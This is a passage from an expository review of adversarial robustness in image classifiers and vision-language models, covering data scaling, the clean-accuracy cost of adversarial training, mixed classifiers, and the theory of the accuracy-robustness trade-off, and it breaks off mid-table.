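The eight attacks behind UA2 also use plain PGD, so DINOv2's 27.7% may be too high for the same reason, and so may its lead of less than two points over the noise-trained transformer. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that future work compare results with AutoAttack. AutoAttack covers only norm-bounded noise, but pixelation or snowfall attacks could use its better step sizes and loss functions to search their own settings.

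### More data or larger networks

DINOv2 also did best in a later study of 36 networks, this time without an attacker searching for changes that would fool the network. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared networks trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. They used six groups of changes: random colour shifts, two kinds of geometric mask, objects moved to new backgrounds, the corruptions of ImageNet-C, and drawings, paintings and other artistic versions of ImageNet objects. They measured the share of correctly classified pictures that a network got wrong after a change.

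This failure rate fell by about 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training data, and by about 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in network size. But larger networks usually train on more data, so part of the first effect really belongs to the second. A joint formula separates them:

failure rate ≈ 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(D) − 12.53 · log₁₀(N),

where D is the number of training pictures and N the number of weights in the network. With network size held constant, ten times more data lowers the failure rate by only half a point.

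The formula predicts a failure rate of about 20% for the largest DINOv2 network, which has 1.14 billion weights and was trained on 142 million pictures. The actual rate was 10.3%, the lowest of all. Two SigLIP networks, which learn to match pictures with text, came close to this rate after training on about 155 times as many pictures. Because DINOv2's pictures came from a curated collection, Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that careful selection of training pictures matters more than their number.

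That is plausible, but DINOv2 also differs from the others in its training method, and the study compares finished networks without varying one factor at a time. Among CLIP networks of the same size, training on 2.5 billion pictures instead of 400 million similar ones lowered the failure rate from 27.1% to 24.3%. A network trained on 2 billion pictures filtered for quality had a failure rate of 24.0%, but under the densest mask it failed more often than the one trained on 400 million (87.7% compared with 83.0%). Zimmerli and colleagues suspect that the filter had removed pictures of partly hidden objects.

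They also further trained three ResNet-50 networks on pictures with geometric masks. The protection carried over to masks with other shapes, sizes and angles. With five-sided and twenty-sided shapes, the retrained networks failed on fewer than 16% of pictures, compared with 38.7% and 46.8% for the ordinary network. Accuracy on unaltered pictures stayed between 75% and 77%. But the protection did not carry over to masks in new colours, so even a small change within one family of attacks could defeat it.

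Six people took a similar test with ten easily distinguished classes and labelled more than 93% of pictures correctly under a dense mask at half opacity. The ordinary ResNet-50 labelled 26.2% correctly, a mid-sized DINOv2 network 86.5%, and a ResNet-50 retrained on a sparser, fainter mask 87.2%. The gap between people and networks is much smaller here than on ImageNet-UA, probably because nobody had searched for the most harmful mask for each picture.

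### Vision-language models

Many newer systems combine an image network with a language model, so that they can describe a picture or answer questions about it. The image network is often CLIP, and several research groups have trained CLIP further on adversarial noise to make it more robust. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested whether this helps with other misleading pictures. They compared 22 models, including six adversarially trained versions of CLIP, on three kinds of picture:

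- objects with a misleading word on them, such as a cat with a label that reads "dog"
- ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 networks got wrong but people label correctly about 90% of the time
- animals that an image generator drew from odd descriptions, such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day"

The third group is an unrestricted attack in the strict sense. A genetic algorithm started with 20 descriptions per animal and combined and altered them over eight generations, keeping those whose pictures fooled a classifier. A CLIP score, not a human judge, measured whether the pictures still matched the animal.

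The adversarially trained CLIP models did worse than ordinary CLIP on real photographs with misleading words, averaging 31.6%, and on ImageNet-A, averaging 34.2%. Jia and colleagues describe the two groups' accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures as comparable, so a general loss of accuracy probably doesn't explain all of the difference. Maps of which image regions influenced the answer showed that ordinary CLIP often relied on the added text. In the adversarially trained models, the influence was more spread out, but the text still caused errors.

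SigLIP2, a newer model in the SigLIP family, had no adversarial training but did best in nearly every test. Jia and colleagues suggest this is because its training pictures were more varied, though SigLIP2 also uses a different loss. None of the pictures in the three collections was optimised against SigLIP2. The random and searched versions of ImageNet-UA show that a network can do well on difficult pictures and still fail almost completely when an attacker uses the network's gradients.

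Adding adversarial training at the end may also be the wrong approach. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP model on web-scale adversarial pictures from the start, then used adversarial training again while teaching a language model to use it. They report robustness about 20% higher than the previous best on ImageNet and about 30% higher for image captions. They also report that their models recognised unaltered pictures better and produced fewer invented details than comparable models. These gains concern adversarial changes to the picture, which are a different problem from misleading words or unusual scenes.

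*When Surfaces Lie (2026)* finds that vision-language models are vulnerable to deformations that look like wrinkles in a surface. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models (2026)* cites a benchmark of 14 kinds of image damage in which accuracy and robustness were only weakly related. It also cites a study of 84 CLIP models in which sensitivity to blur depended strongly on the type of image network.

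In an example from *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models (2026)*, researchers paired a language model with each of three robust image networks. They tested the three versions on a photograph of a vase on a table, blurred as if through frosted glass. At the two mildest of five blur levels, all three versions mentioned the vase. At the third level, only one did, and the other two described a room. At the fourth, none mentioned the vase, and one described a window with a view of trees.

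## How much clean accuracy adversarial training costs

In Kaufmann and colleagues' tests on unseen attacks, strong noise training lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy on ImageNet by at least 20 points compared with an ordinary version of the network. Bunzel found that such comparisons are rare. Researchers usually compare a new robust model's clean and robust accuracy only with those of earlier robust models.

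A robust model's clean accuracy of 84% is hard to interpret without an ordinary model's accuracy on the same pictures. Many users might accept a two-point drop from 86%, but if the ordinary model gets 94%, the drop is ten points and the robust model may be useless in practice.

### Matching robust models with ordinary ones

Bunzel collected all 186 models from four RobustBench rankings and compared their clean accuracy with that of several ordinary models:

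- the best one on Papers with Code, a website that lists published test scores
- the median one on the same list
- the best one published by the year in which the robust model appeared
- one with the same architecture, meaning the same type and size of network

Comparing a robust model with the best available model measures how much accuracy a user gives up by choosing the robust one. Comparing it with a model of the same architecture comes closer to isolating the effect of adversarial training, since robust models often use older types of network. Bunzel matched architectures by hand and found a match for 184 of the 186 models.

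The table gives the average gaps in percentage points. CIFAR-100 has pictures of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes.

| Dataset and noise limit | Robust models | Clean accuracy | Gap to best | Gap to best by that year | Gap to median | Gap to same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 11.9 | 11.4 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
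| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 29.4 | 24.3 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 17.8 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

The gap in clean accuracy is smallest for L2 noise, probably because a limit of 0.5 allows much smaller changes than L∞ noise of 8/255. On ImageNet, the gap can nearly double depending on which ordinary model is the baseline, because the ordinary models on the list range from 38.1% to 91.0%.

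The most robust models lose less clean accuracy than average. Among 98 CIFAR-10 models tested against L∞ noise, the ten most robust trail the best ordinary model by an average of 5.9 points in clean accuracy, compared with 12.0 for all 98. Larger networks and more training images have raised clean and robust accuracy together, so high robust accuracy doesn't imply especially low clean accuracy.

### Changes over the years

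The next table compares the average robust model of each year with the best ordinary model published by then.

| Year | CIFAR-10 (L∞), clean accuracy | Gap | ImageNet, clean accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.1% | 6.4 | – | – |
| 2019 | 87.0% | 12.4 | 62.6% | 25.0 |
| 2020 | 84.6% | 14.9 | 60.3% | 30.0 |
| 2021 | 88.4% | 11.1 | – | – |
| 2022 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 72.6% | 18.4 |
| 2023 | 93.2% | 6.3 | 75.9% | 15.1 |
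| 2024 | 91.4% | 8.1 | 77.4% | 13.7 |

Since 2020, the gap in clean accuracy has roughly halved on both datasets, nearly all because robust models improved. The best ordinary model's accuracy has stayed at 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and risen by less than a point on ImageNet.

The small gap in 2018 is misleading. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 score listed for that year is 93.57%, but WideResNet-28-10 had already reached 96.0% in 2016. The CIFAR lists contain only 20 to 22 models each, so one missing entry can change the result considerably.

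### Problems with the matches

For 94 of the 184 models, Bunzel found no published ordinary score for the exact architecture and used the score of a related one. For example, the stand-in for WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10 is WideResNet-40-8, which scores 95.34%. WideResNet-28-10 scores 96.0%, and WideResNet-70-16 is much larger than either. An ordinary WideResNet-70-16 would probably do better than its stand-in, so the true gap is probably larger.

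On CIFAR-100, the stand-ins seem to cause an error in the other direction. The most robust model's clean accuracy of 75.13% and stated gap of 20.21 points imply an ordinary score of 95.34%. This is exactly the stand-in's score on CIFAR-10, whereas WideResNet-28-10 gets only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The largest gap, 34.48 points, fits the same mistake, since adding it to the 60.86% clean accuracy that RobustBench lists for a WideResNet-70-16 also gives 95.34%. Using 80.75% for the six models of this type would lower the average gap from 17.5 to about 15.2 points.

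Counting only exact matches, the average gap is 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 under L∞ noise, 4.0 under L2 noise, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These figures are more reliable, although the CIFAR-100 average includes only ten models and the L2 average only nine. Some of the paper's captions are also wrong. According to one, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the tables include models above 93%.

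Even an exact match doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the two networks may have learned from different data or with different training recipes. Many of the best robust models trained on millions of generated images, which RobustBench doesn't count as extra data. For ImageNet, Bunzel used ordinary networks trained with their original recipes, although improved versions were available, so the gap looks smaller than it would with those versions. To measure the loss of clean accuracy properly, someone would have to train each network with and without adversarial training, on the same images and with equally good recipes.

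### When the robust model comes out ahead

RobustBench includes an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 and a robust one from Wang, Pang and colleagues, who used 20 million generated images. Their scores on CIFAR-10 translate into the following numbers of correct answers per 10,000 images:

| Images | Ordinary network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| None attacked | 9,478 | 9,244 |
| All attacked | 0 | 6,731 |

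The robust network loses 234 correct answers if nobody attacks and saves 6,731 if someone attacks every image. Let q be the share of images that an attacker alters. The robust network comes out ahead when

6,731 · q > 234 · (1 − q),

which means when q is greater than 234/(234 + 6,731), or about 3.4%. At that share, both networks get about 9,160 answers right.

The result depends on which ordinary network is used for comparison. If that network's accuracy were 96.0%, the figure Bunzel uses for the same architecture, the robust network would give 356 fewer correct answers and the threshold would rise to 5.0%. The calculation that Gilmer and colleagues reproduced for an earlier defence gave a threshold of 7.1%.

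More generally, the threshold is the loss in clean accuracy divided by the sum of that loss and the gain in accuracy under attack. If ordinary networks get everything wrong under attack, a robust model with average scores breaks even when about 12% of images are attacked on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, using the 14-point gap from exact matches, it breaks even at about 30%.

These thresholds apply only if all mistakes are equally harmful. If an error caused by an attacker does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the 3.4% threshold falls to about 0.35%. Spam filters also face attacks far more often than programs that sort holiday photographs.

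### Thresholds for other kinds of change

Bunzel's comparisons all concern norm-bounded noise, so they don't show how much clean accuracy a model loses when it is protected against blur, recolouring or generated pictures. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) describe robustness to small norm-bounded changes as necessary but not sufficient. The leaderboard excludes some types of defence, such as those that alter the picture at random or run an optimisation before classifying it, because standard attacks can't test them reliably.

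The threshold can be far higher when the attacker uses a change that noise training barely protects against. In Hosseini and Poovendran's tests, the noise-trained network was 6.3 points less accurate than an ordinary network on clean pictures and only 2.7 points more accurate under colour shifts. An attacker would have to recolour more than 70% of the pictures before the noise-trained network was more accurate overall. This figure is rough because the two networks had different architectures.

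Ordinary networks cope with much random corruption. RobustBench lists the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 at 73.46% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures. A larger network trained on L∞ noise and extra data has 91.10% accuracy on clean pictures and 81.84% on corrupted ones, so it is more accurate overall than the ordinary network once more than about 31% of pictures are corrupted. A network of the same larger size trained without the extra data has 85.29% and 76.37%, so more than about 77% of pictures must be corrupted before it is more accurate overall than the ordinary network.

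### Mixing a robust and an ordinary classifier

One way to recover clean accuracy is to combine the answers of a robust network and an ordinary one. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) do this without further training in *MixedNUTS*. They observed that robust networks are usually much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even if the right answers are for attacked pictures and the wrong ones are for clean pictures. An ordinary network under attack is often extremely confident in the wrong label, so its confidence is not a useful guide to whether it is right.

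The method therefore uses only the ordinary network's choice of class and ignores its confidence. The chosen class gets a probability of 1 and all others get 0. The combined probability of each class is then

(1 − α) · ordinary + α · robust,

where α is at least one half. Suppose that α = 0.8 and the ordinary network chooses "dog". If the robust network gives "cat" 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, the combined values are 0.40 for "cat" and 0.52 for "dog", so "dog" wins. If the robust network gives "cat" 0.7 and "dog" 0.2, "cat" wins by 0.56 to 0.36. When the two disagree, the robust network is certain to prevail if its favourite class leads the next one by more than (1 − α)/α, which is 0.25 here.

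Before mixing, the method adjusts the robust network's class scores to make it more confident in clear predictions and less confident in close ones. It puts the scores on a common scale, pushes low scores towards zero and raises the rest to a power, which was 4 for CIFAR-10. It then searches 512 combinations of settings to choose α and the strength of these changes, so that the mixture loses no more robustness than the user allows. The search takes less than ten seconds on a laptop, but a longer attack on a sample of pictures must be run first.

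| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 98.50% | 0.00% |
| | Robust | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| | Mixed | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 91.38% | 0.00% |
| | Robust | 75.22% | 42.67% |
| | Mixed | 83.08% | 41.80% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 86.18% | 0.00% |
| | Robust | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| | Mixed | 81.48% | 58.50% |

On CIFAR-100, mixing closed almost half of the gap between the two networks and lowered robust accuracy by less than one point. By the same calculation as before, the mixture is the better choice unless an attacker alters more than 90% of the pictures. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, mixing closed a little over a third of the gap, and the thresholds are about 59% and 71%, respectively.

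Turning the ordinary network's answer into a 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the others removes its gradient, which could cause gradient-based attacks to miss errors. Bai and colleagues therefore gave the attacker a smooth substitute for the mixture. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 42.97% under an attack that had to compute gradients through the full confidence adjustment and 41.80% under one that could mostly bypass it. The gradient-free Square Attack found no further errors after the stronger attack, so the robust scores are probably close to correct.

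Running both networks in the mixture adds about 25% to the computation on CIFAR-10, where the robust network is much slower than the ordinary one, and doubles it on ImageNet. Part of the gain in clean accuracy comes from the extra data used to train the ordinary networks. Mixing is a practical way to use adversarially trained networks, but it doesn't reduce the clean accuracy that they lose through adversarial training.

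### Weaker attacks on borderline pictures

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, try to reduce the loss of clean accuracy during training. They studied borderline training pictures, which the network classifies correctly until noise of only 0.8/255 pushes them into another class. Weakening the training attack on these pictures hardly affected the network's final robustness, and choosing the right attack strength for them improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other pictures greatly reduced robustness.

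Their method therefore uses a lower noise limit for borderline pictures. It also makes two randomly varied copies of each picture, attacks both and blends the results. A penalty pushes the network's prediction for the blend towards the average of its predictions for the two unattacked copies. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for one copy and 0.7 for the other, an equal blend of the attacked copies should get 0.8. This is meant to make the network's output change gradually as the picture changes, without switching to a different label.

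The table shows averages over three runs. Consistency training is an earlier method that makes predictions for two attacked copies agree.

| Network and dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Plain adversarial | 82.92% | 46.74% |
| | Consistency | 83.42% | 47.72% |
| | Robust Alignment | 83.69% | 47.94% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | Plain adversarial | 87.49% | 50.96% |
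| | Robust Alignment | 87.54% | 51.76% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Plain adversarial | 56.56% | 25.02% |
| | Consistency | 58.53% | 25.39% |
| | Robust Alignment | 58.53% | 25.65% |

Robust Alignment improved both clean and robust accuracy in all three cases, which is unusual. By contrast, Gonçalves and colleagues' module raised ResNet-18's robust accuracy but lowered its clean accuracy by 0.7 points. Robust Alignment's gains are small, though, and its lead over consistency training is about as large as the variation between runs. An ordinary ResNet-18 gets 93.02% on CIFAR-10 in Bunzel's data, so Robust Alignment recovered less than one of the ten points that plain adversarial training had removed.

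Giving clean pictures more weight in training can also shift the balance between clean accuracy and robustness. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes training that mixes clean pictures with several levels of noise. Doubling the weight on clean pictures raised the clean accuracy of WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 from 94.19% to 94.56% but lowered its accuracy at 8/255 from 48.27% to 46.63%. With ResNet-18, the same change raised clean accuracy from 92.08% to 92.77% and accuracy at 8/255 from 43.45% to 44.85%, so more weight on clean pictures doesn't always reduce robustness.

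## Whether the loss of accuracy is unavoidable

Robust Alignment and mixed classifiers recover only part of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. Some researchers argue that, because of the task itself, no training method may be able to avoid part of this loss. Others argue that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, but that current methods fail to find one or have too little data.

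### One reliable feature and many weak ones

The best-known argument that robustness and accuracy inherently conflict comes from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). It uses a task with a label y of +1 or −1, one strong feature and many weak ones, like the task Tramèr and Boneh used to show a conflict between two attacks. The first feature is the strong one, and it equals y with probability p, which might be 95%. Each weak feature has a mean of ηy, where η is small, and a standard deviation of 1.

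With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the sign of their average gives the correct label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can make that sign wrong 99.9% of the time, but barely affects the first feature.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

p/(1 − p) · δ

against an attacker who can change each feature by 2η or more. With p = 0.95, the factor in front of δ is 19. A clean accuracy of 99% therefore allows at most 19% robust accuracy, and 96% allows at most 76%. At 95% the conflict disappears, because a classifier that uses only the first feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

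The proof depends on examples in which the first feature and the weak ones point to different labels. The first feature is right in 95% of examples. Without an attack, the weak features point to the correct label, so they disagree with the first feature in the other 5%. The attack makes them point to the wrong label, so they disagree with the first feature in the 95% where it is right. The classifier receives the same kind of input in both cases. To reach 99% clean accuracy, it can be wrong on at most 1% of all examples, so it must follow the weak features in at least four fifths of the disagreements. Under attack it follows them just as often, so it is right on at most a fifth of the 95%, or 19% of all examples.

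More data would not help, because the bound applies to every classifier. Tsipras and colleagues also show that, for linear classifiers, ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives 95% for both. Adversarial training would be a good choice for anyone who expects an attack, but it lowers clean accuracy.

The theorem assumes that nothing else in the data could correct the first feature's mistakes. Many researchers doubt that this holds for photographs, since people recognise them accurately and aren't fooled by faint noise. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people do worse than machine learning models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle details that people ignore.

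### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether networks use such details. They call a feature useful if it is correlated with the label, and robust if it stays correlated after the worst permitted change. Weak features like those in the theorem are useful but not robust.

Their main experiment trains a network on pictures that all seem to have the wrong label:

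1. Take a training picture, such as a dog, and pick another class at random, such as "cat".
2. Add a small amount of noise that makes an ordinary network label the picture "cat".
3. Store the picture with the label "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way, and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

The new network classified 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the original pictures. Random guessing would get 10%. On Restricted ImageNet, which merges related ImageNet animals into a few broad classes, the figures were 87.9% and 96.6%. Since the visible objects in the training pictures had nothing to do with the labels, the network must have learned mostly from the noise, and what it learned also helped it classify real photographs.

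The noise can alter visible features slightly, so these features may have carried a little information about the labels. In a second version, Ilyas and colleagues therefore chose each new label by a fixed rule. For example, every dog was labelled "cat". A network that learned the visible features of dogs from this set would call real dogs cats. The network trained on this set still classified 43.7% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly.

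They also ran the reverse experiment, rebuilding each training picture so that it contained mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these pictures, without any attacks, produced a fairly robust classifier.

These results suggest that adversarial training lowers accuracy because it stops a network from using information that helps on clean pictures. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the fragile features are useful. Even if they are, the loss may be avoidable. Ilyas and colleagues describe a task in which many classifiers are perfectly accurate. Ordinary training finds a fragile one, while adversarial training finds one that is also perfectly robust.

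### TRADES and the weight β

TRADES, the training method mentioned in earlier comparisons, lets the trainer choose how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start by splitting the errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = ordinary error + boundary error.

Ordinary error is the share of clean pictures that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to the boundary between classes for a permitted change to push them across. For example, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has 87.30% clean and 47.04% robust accuracy. Its robust error of 53.0% consists of 12.7% ordinary and 40.3% boundary error. A TRADES network with 84.92% clean and 56.61% robust accuracy has 15.1% ordinary and 28.3% boundary error. The TRADES network makes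 slightly more mistakes on clean pictures, but permitted changes can overturn far fewer of its correct answers.

TRADES gives each part its own term in the loss. It minimises the average over pictures of

loss(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of loss(f(x), f(x′)),

where f(x) is the list of class probabilities and x′ is any version of x within the noise limit. The first term compares the prediction for the clean picture with the correct label. The second compares the predictions for the clean and attacked pictures with each other and doesn't use the label. If the two terms are 0.1 and 0.2, the total is 0.3 with β = 1 and 1.3 with β = 6. A high β thus makes the network concentrate on giving steady predictions, even if some of them are wrong. In the extreme, a network that gives the same answer for every picture is perfectly steady.

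Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and tested it against 20 steps of PGD at about 8/255:

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises accuracy under attack by 18.2. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but raises accuracy under attack by only 6.0. On MNIST, with noise of up to 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by a quarter of a point and raises accuracy under attack by 4.6 points, so the loss of clean accuracy depends strongly on the task.

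The table shows a trade-off for one network and one training method. The split into two errors doesn't imply a trade-off, because both errors could in principle be zero. Zhang and colleagues show that a trade-off can be unavoidable, using a line divided into segments of length ε, the attack limit, with alternating labels. The most accurate classifier makes no ordinary errors, but an attacker can always change the classifier's answer by moving a point into a neighbouring segment. A classifier that always answers +1 is wrong 50% of the time, with or without an attack. In this example, though, the correct label also changes within the attack limit, which is not supposed to happen with faint noise on photographs.

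### How far apart the classes lie

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, looked for such overlaps in real image collections by measuring the distance from each picture to the nearest picture of a different class. If two pictures of different classes are more than 2ε apart, no attack limited to ε can turn both into the same picture. The table gives the smallest L∞ distances they found.

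| Dataset | Closest pair within the training set | Closest pair of a test and a training picture | Twice the usual attack limit (2ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.01 |

All the distances exceed 2ε, once one leaves out a few extremely noisy pictures and duplicates with conflicting labels in the last two collections.

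Yang and colleagues then prove that when all possible pictures of different classes are at least 2r apart, there is a classifier that makes no mistakes on clean pictures or under attacks of size r. This classifier measures the distance from a picture to the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class. Suppose the classes are 0.212 apart, as in the CIFAR-10 training set, and an attacker changes a picture of a cat by 0.031. The altered picture is at most 0.031 from a picture of a cat and at least 0.212 − 0.031 = 0.181 from any picture of another class, so the classifier still picks "cat".

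On CIFAR-10, this guarantee would hold only up to half of 0.212, or about 27/255. That is close to the noise levels at which people begin to see a different class, according to the work cited by Tramèr and colleagues.

Yang and colleagues object that the classes overlap in the theoretical task used by Tsipras and colleagues. The task's weak features can take any value, so an example of either class can look like one of the other. Real pictures of different classes appear to be well separated, and the usual attacks are much smaller than the gaps between them.

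But the measured gaps are weaker evidence than they seem, because a finite sample from Tsipras and colleagues' task would also show large gaps. L∞ distance counts only the largest difference in any feature, and with 10,000 weak features, two examples with different labels nearly always differ by more than 5 in at least one. Even the closest such pair in a set of 50,000 examples would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, while the attacker needs to change each feature by at most 0.06. Yet the theorem rules out a classifier for this task that is both highly accurate and robust on new examples.

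The theorem of Yang and colleagues requires every possible image of one class to be separated from every possible image of the others, which no one can measure on a finite dataset. They acknowledge this but argue that images close to another class must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets.

### Why training may miss a classifier that exists

The classifier in the proof also needs the distance to every possible picture of a cat, including pictures nobody has taken, but a real training set has only some of them. A new picture of a cat could easily be closer to a training picture of a truck than to any training picture of a cat, and the theorem gives no way to fill in the missing pictures.

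Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that the main problem is generalizing from training pictures to new ones. On CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training reached 99.84% clean accuracy and about 93% accuracy under attack on the training pictures, but 83.51% and 43.51% on the test pictures. The network was therefore flexible enough to be both accurate and robust on the 50,000 training pictures, but most of the robustness didn't extend to new ones.

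They also measured how steeply a network's outputs can change within the noise limit. A steep network can jump from one label to another after a tiny change to the image. The average steepness was 426 after ordinary training, 26 after plain adversarial training and 13 after TRADES with β = 6. Both adversarial methods made networks smoother, so a lack of smoothness alone does not explain the remaining errors.

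Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, is a common way to improve results on new pictures. Adding it to TRADES raised clean accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but not to the level of ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, with β = 6, robust accuracy rose from 48.58% to 52.32%, but clean accuracy rose only from 84.46% to 84.69%, still nine points below ordinary training. On SVHN, with β = 3, clean accuracy rose from 91.85% to 94.10%, compared with 96.66% for ordinary training with dropout.

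### Robustness needs more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, prove that a training set can be large enough to train an accurate classifier but too small to train a robust one. In their task, each of two classes has an average image made of d values, and one average is the negative of the other. Each example is its class's average plus random noise.

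Suppose there are 10,000 values, each +1 or −1 in the average picture, and the noise in each value has a standard deviation of 5. The simplest method takes one training example, multiplies it by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. On a new example, the classifier's score favors the correct label by about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is nearly always right.

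An attacker can lower this lead by ε times the sum of the sizes of the weights. Because the weights contain the noise of the training example, that sum is about 41,000. With ε = 0.3, the attack lowers the lead by about 12,000, which is usually enough to change the answer. If the classifier averages ten training examples instead, most of the noise in the weights cancels. The sum falls to about 15,000, and the attack lowers the lead by only 4,500, which almost never changes the answer.

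In general, the number of examples needed for robustness grows in proportion to ε²√d, even though one example is enough for clean accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no method can do much better, since with fewer than roughly ε²√d / log d examples, any learning method's robust accuracy is on average little better than 50%. The constants in these bounds depend on the task, so we can't use them to calculate how many photographs CIFAR-10 would need. But the bounds do show that larger pictures make the problem harder, because doubling a picture's width and height quadruples d and so doubles the number of examples needed.

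This requirement doesn't apply to all data. In a second task, every value is +1 or −1, and noise flips each one with a probability somewhat below one half. A classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 undoes small perturbations, so one example is again enough. This may be why MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white, was an early success for L∞ robustness. Tramèr and Boneh later found that MNIST networks had learned a similar threshold, which didn't stop attacks that changed a few pixels by larger amounts.

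Unlike the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, these results allow for a classifier that is both accurate and robust, given enough data. But they don't explain why clean accuracy falls, because a shortage of data could leave a network fragile without making it less accurate on clean pictures.

### How correct extra examples can do harm

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that, when data are scarce, adding altered examples with correct labels can make predictions on clean examples worse.

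Their simplest case is a linear formula with three weights. The true weights are 1, 0 and 1, and the only training example is (0, 0, 1), with the correct value 1. Many formulas fit this example, and the usual choice is the one with the smallest weights, which are 0, 0 and 1. If an altered example, (1, 1, 0), is added, whose correct value is also 1, the smallest weights that fit both examples are 0.5, 0.5 and 1. This change moves the first weight closer to its true value but moves the second away from its true value.

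Whether this helps depends on how much each input varies in real data. If the second input has ten times the variance of the first, the average squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 10 · 0.25 = 2.75. The extra example was correct, and the true formula fits both examples exactly. The error rises because other formulas also fit them, and the method picked one of those. With enough varied examples, only the true formula would fit, and the increase would disappear.

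On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the clean accuracy lost through adversarial training shrank as they added labelled pictures. Tsipras and colleagues had seen something like the opposite on MNIST, where adversarial training improved clean accuracy with very few pictures and reduced it only as the training set grew. Both findings fit a theoretical result by Min and others, which Raghunathan and colleagues cite. In Min's model, the loss for weak attacks first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to nothing, but the loss never disappears for attacks strong enough to change the correct answer.

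### Using unlabelled pictures

If adversarial training harms accuracy by filling in gaps badly, unlabelled pictures could help fill them in. Robust self-training, which other researchers had proposed to improve robustness, works in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled pictures.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled pictures.
3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets, with a loss that counts clean and attacked pictures.

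The unlabelled pictures keep the new network close to the ordinary one on the kinds of picture that actually occur. The same idea fixes the formula with three weights. If the formula must fit both examples but stay as close as possible to the original predictions on typical inputs, the first two weights become about 0.91 and 0.09, and the squared error falls to 0.09, much lower than before the altered example was added.

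For linear formulas, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that robust self-training never has a higher clean error than ordinary training, and that attacks add no further error. The proof assumes labels without noise, unlimited unlabelled data and attacks that never change the correct answer. Deep networks trained on a finite set of photographs don't meet these conditions, so the practical test matters more. It used CIFAR-10, noise of 8/255 and 500,000 unlabelled pictures:

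| Training | Unlabelled pictures | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Plain adversarial | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
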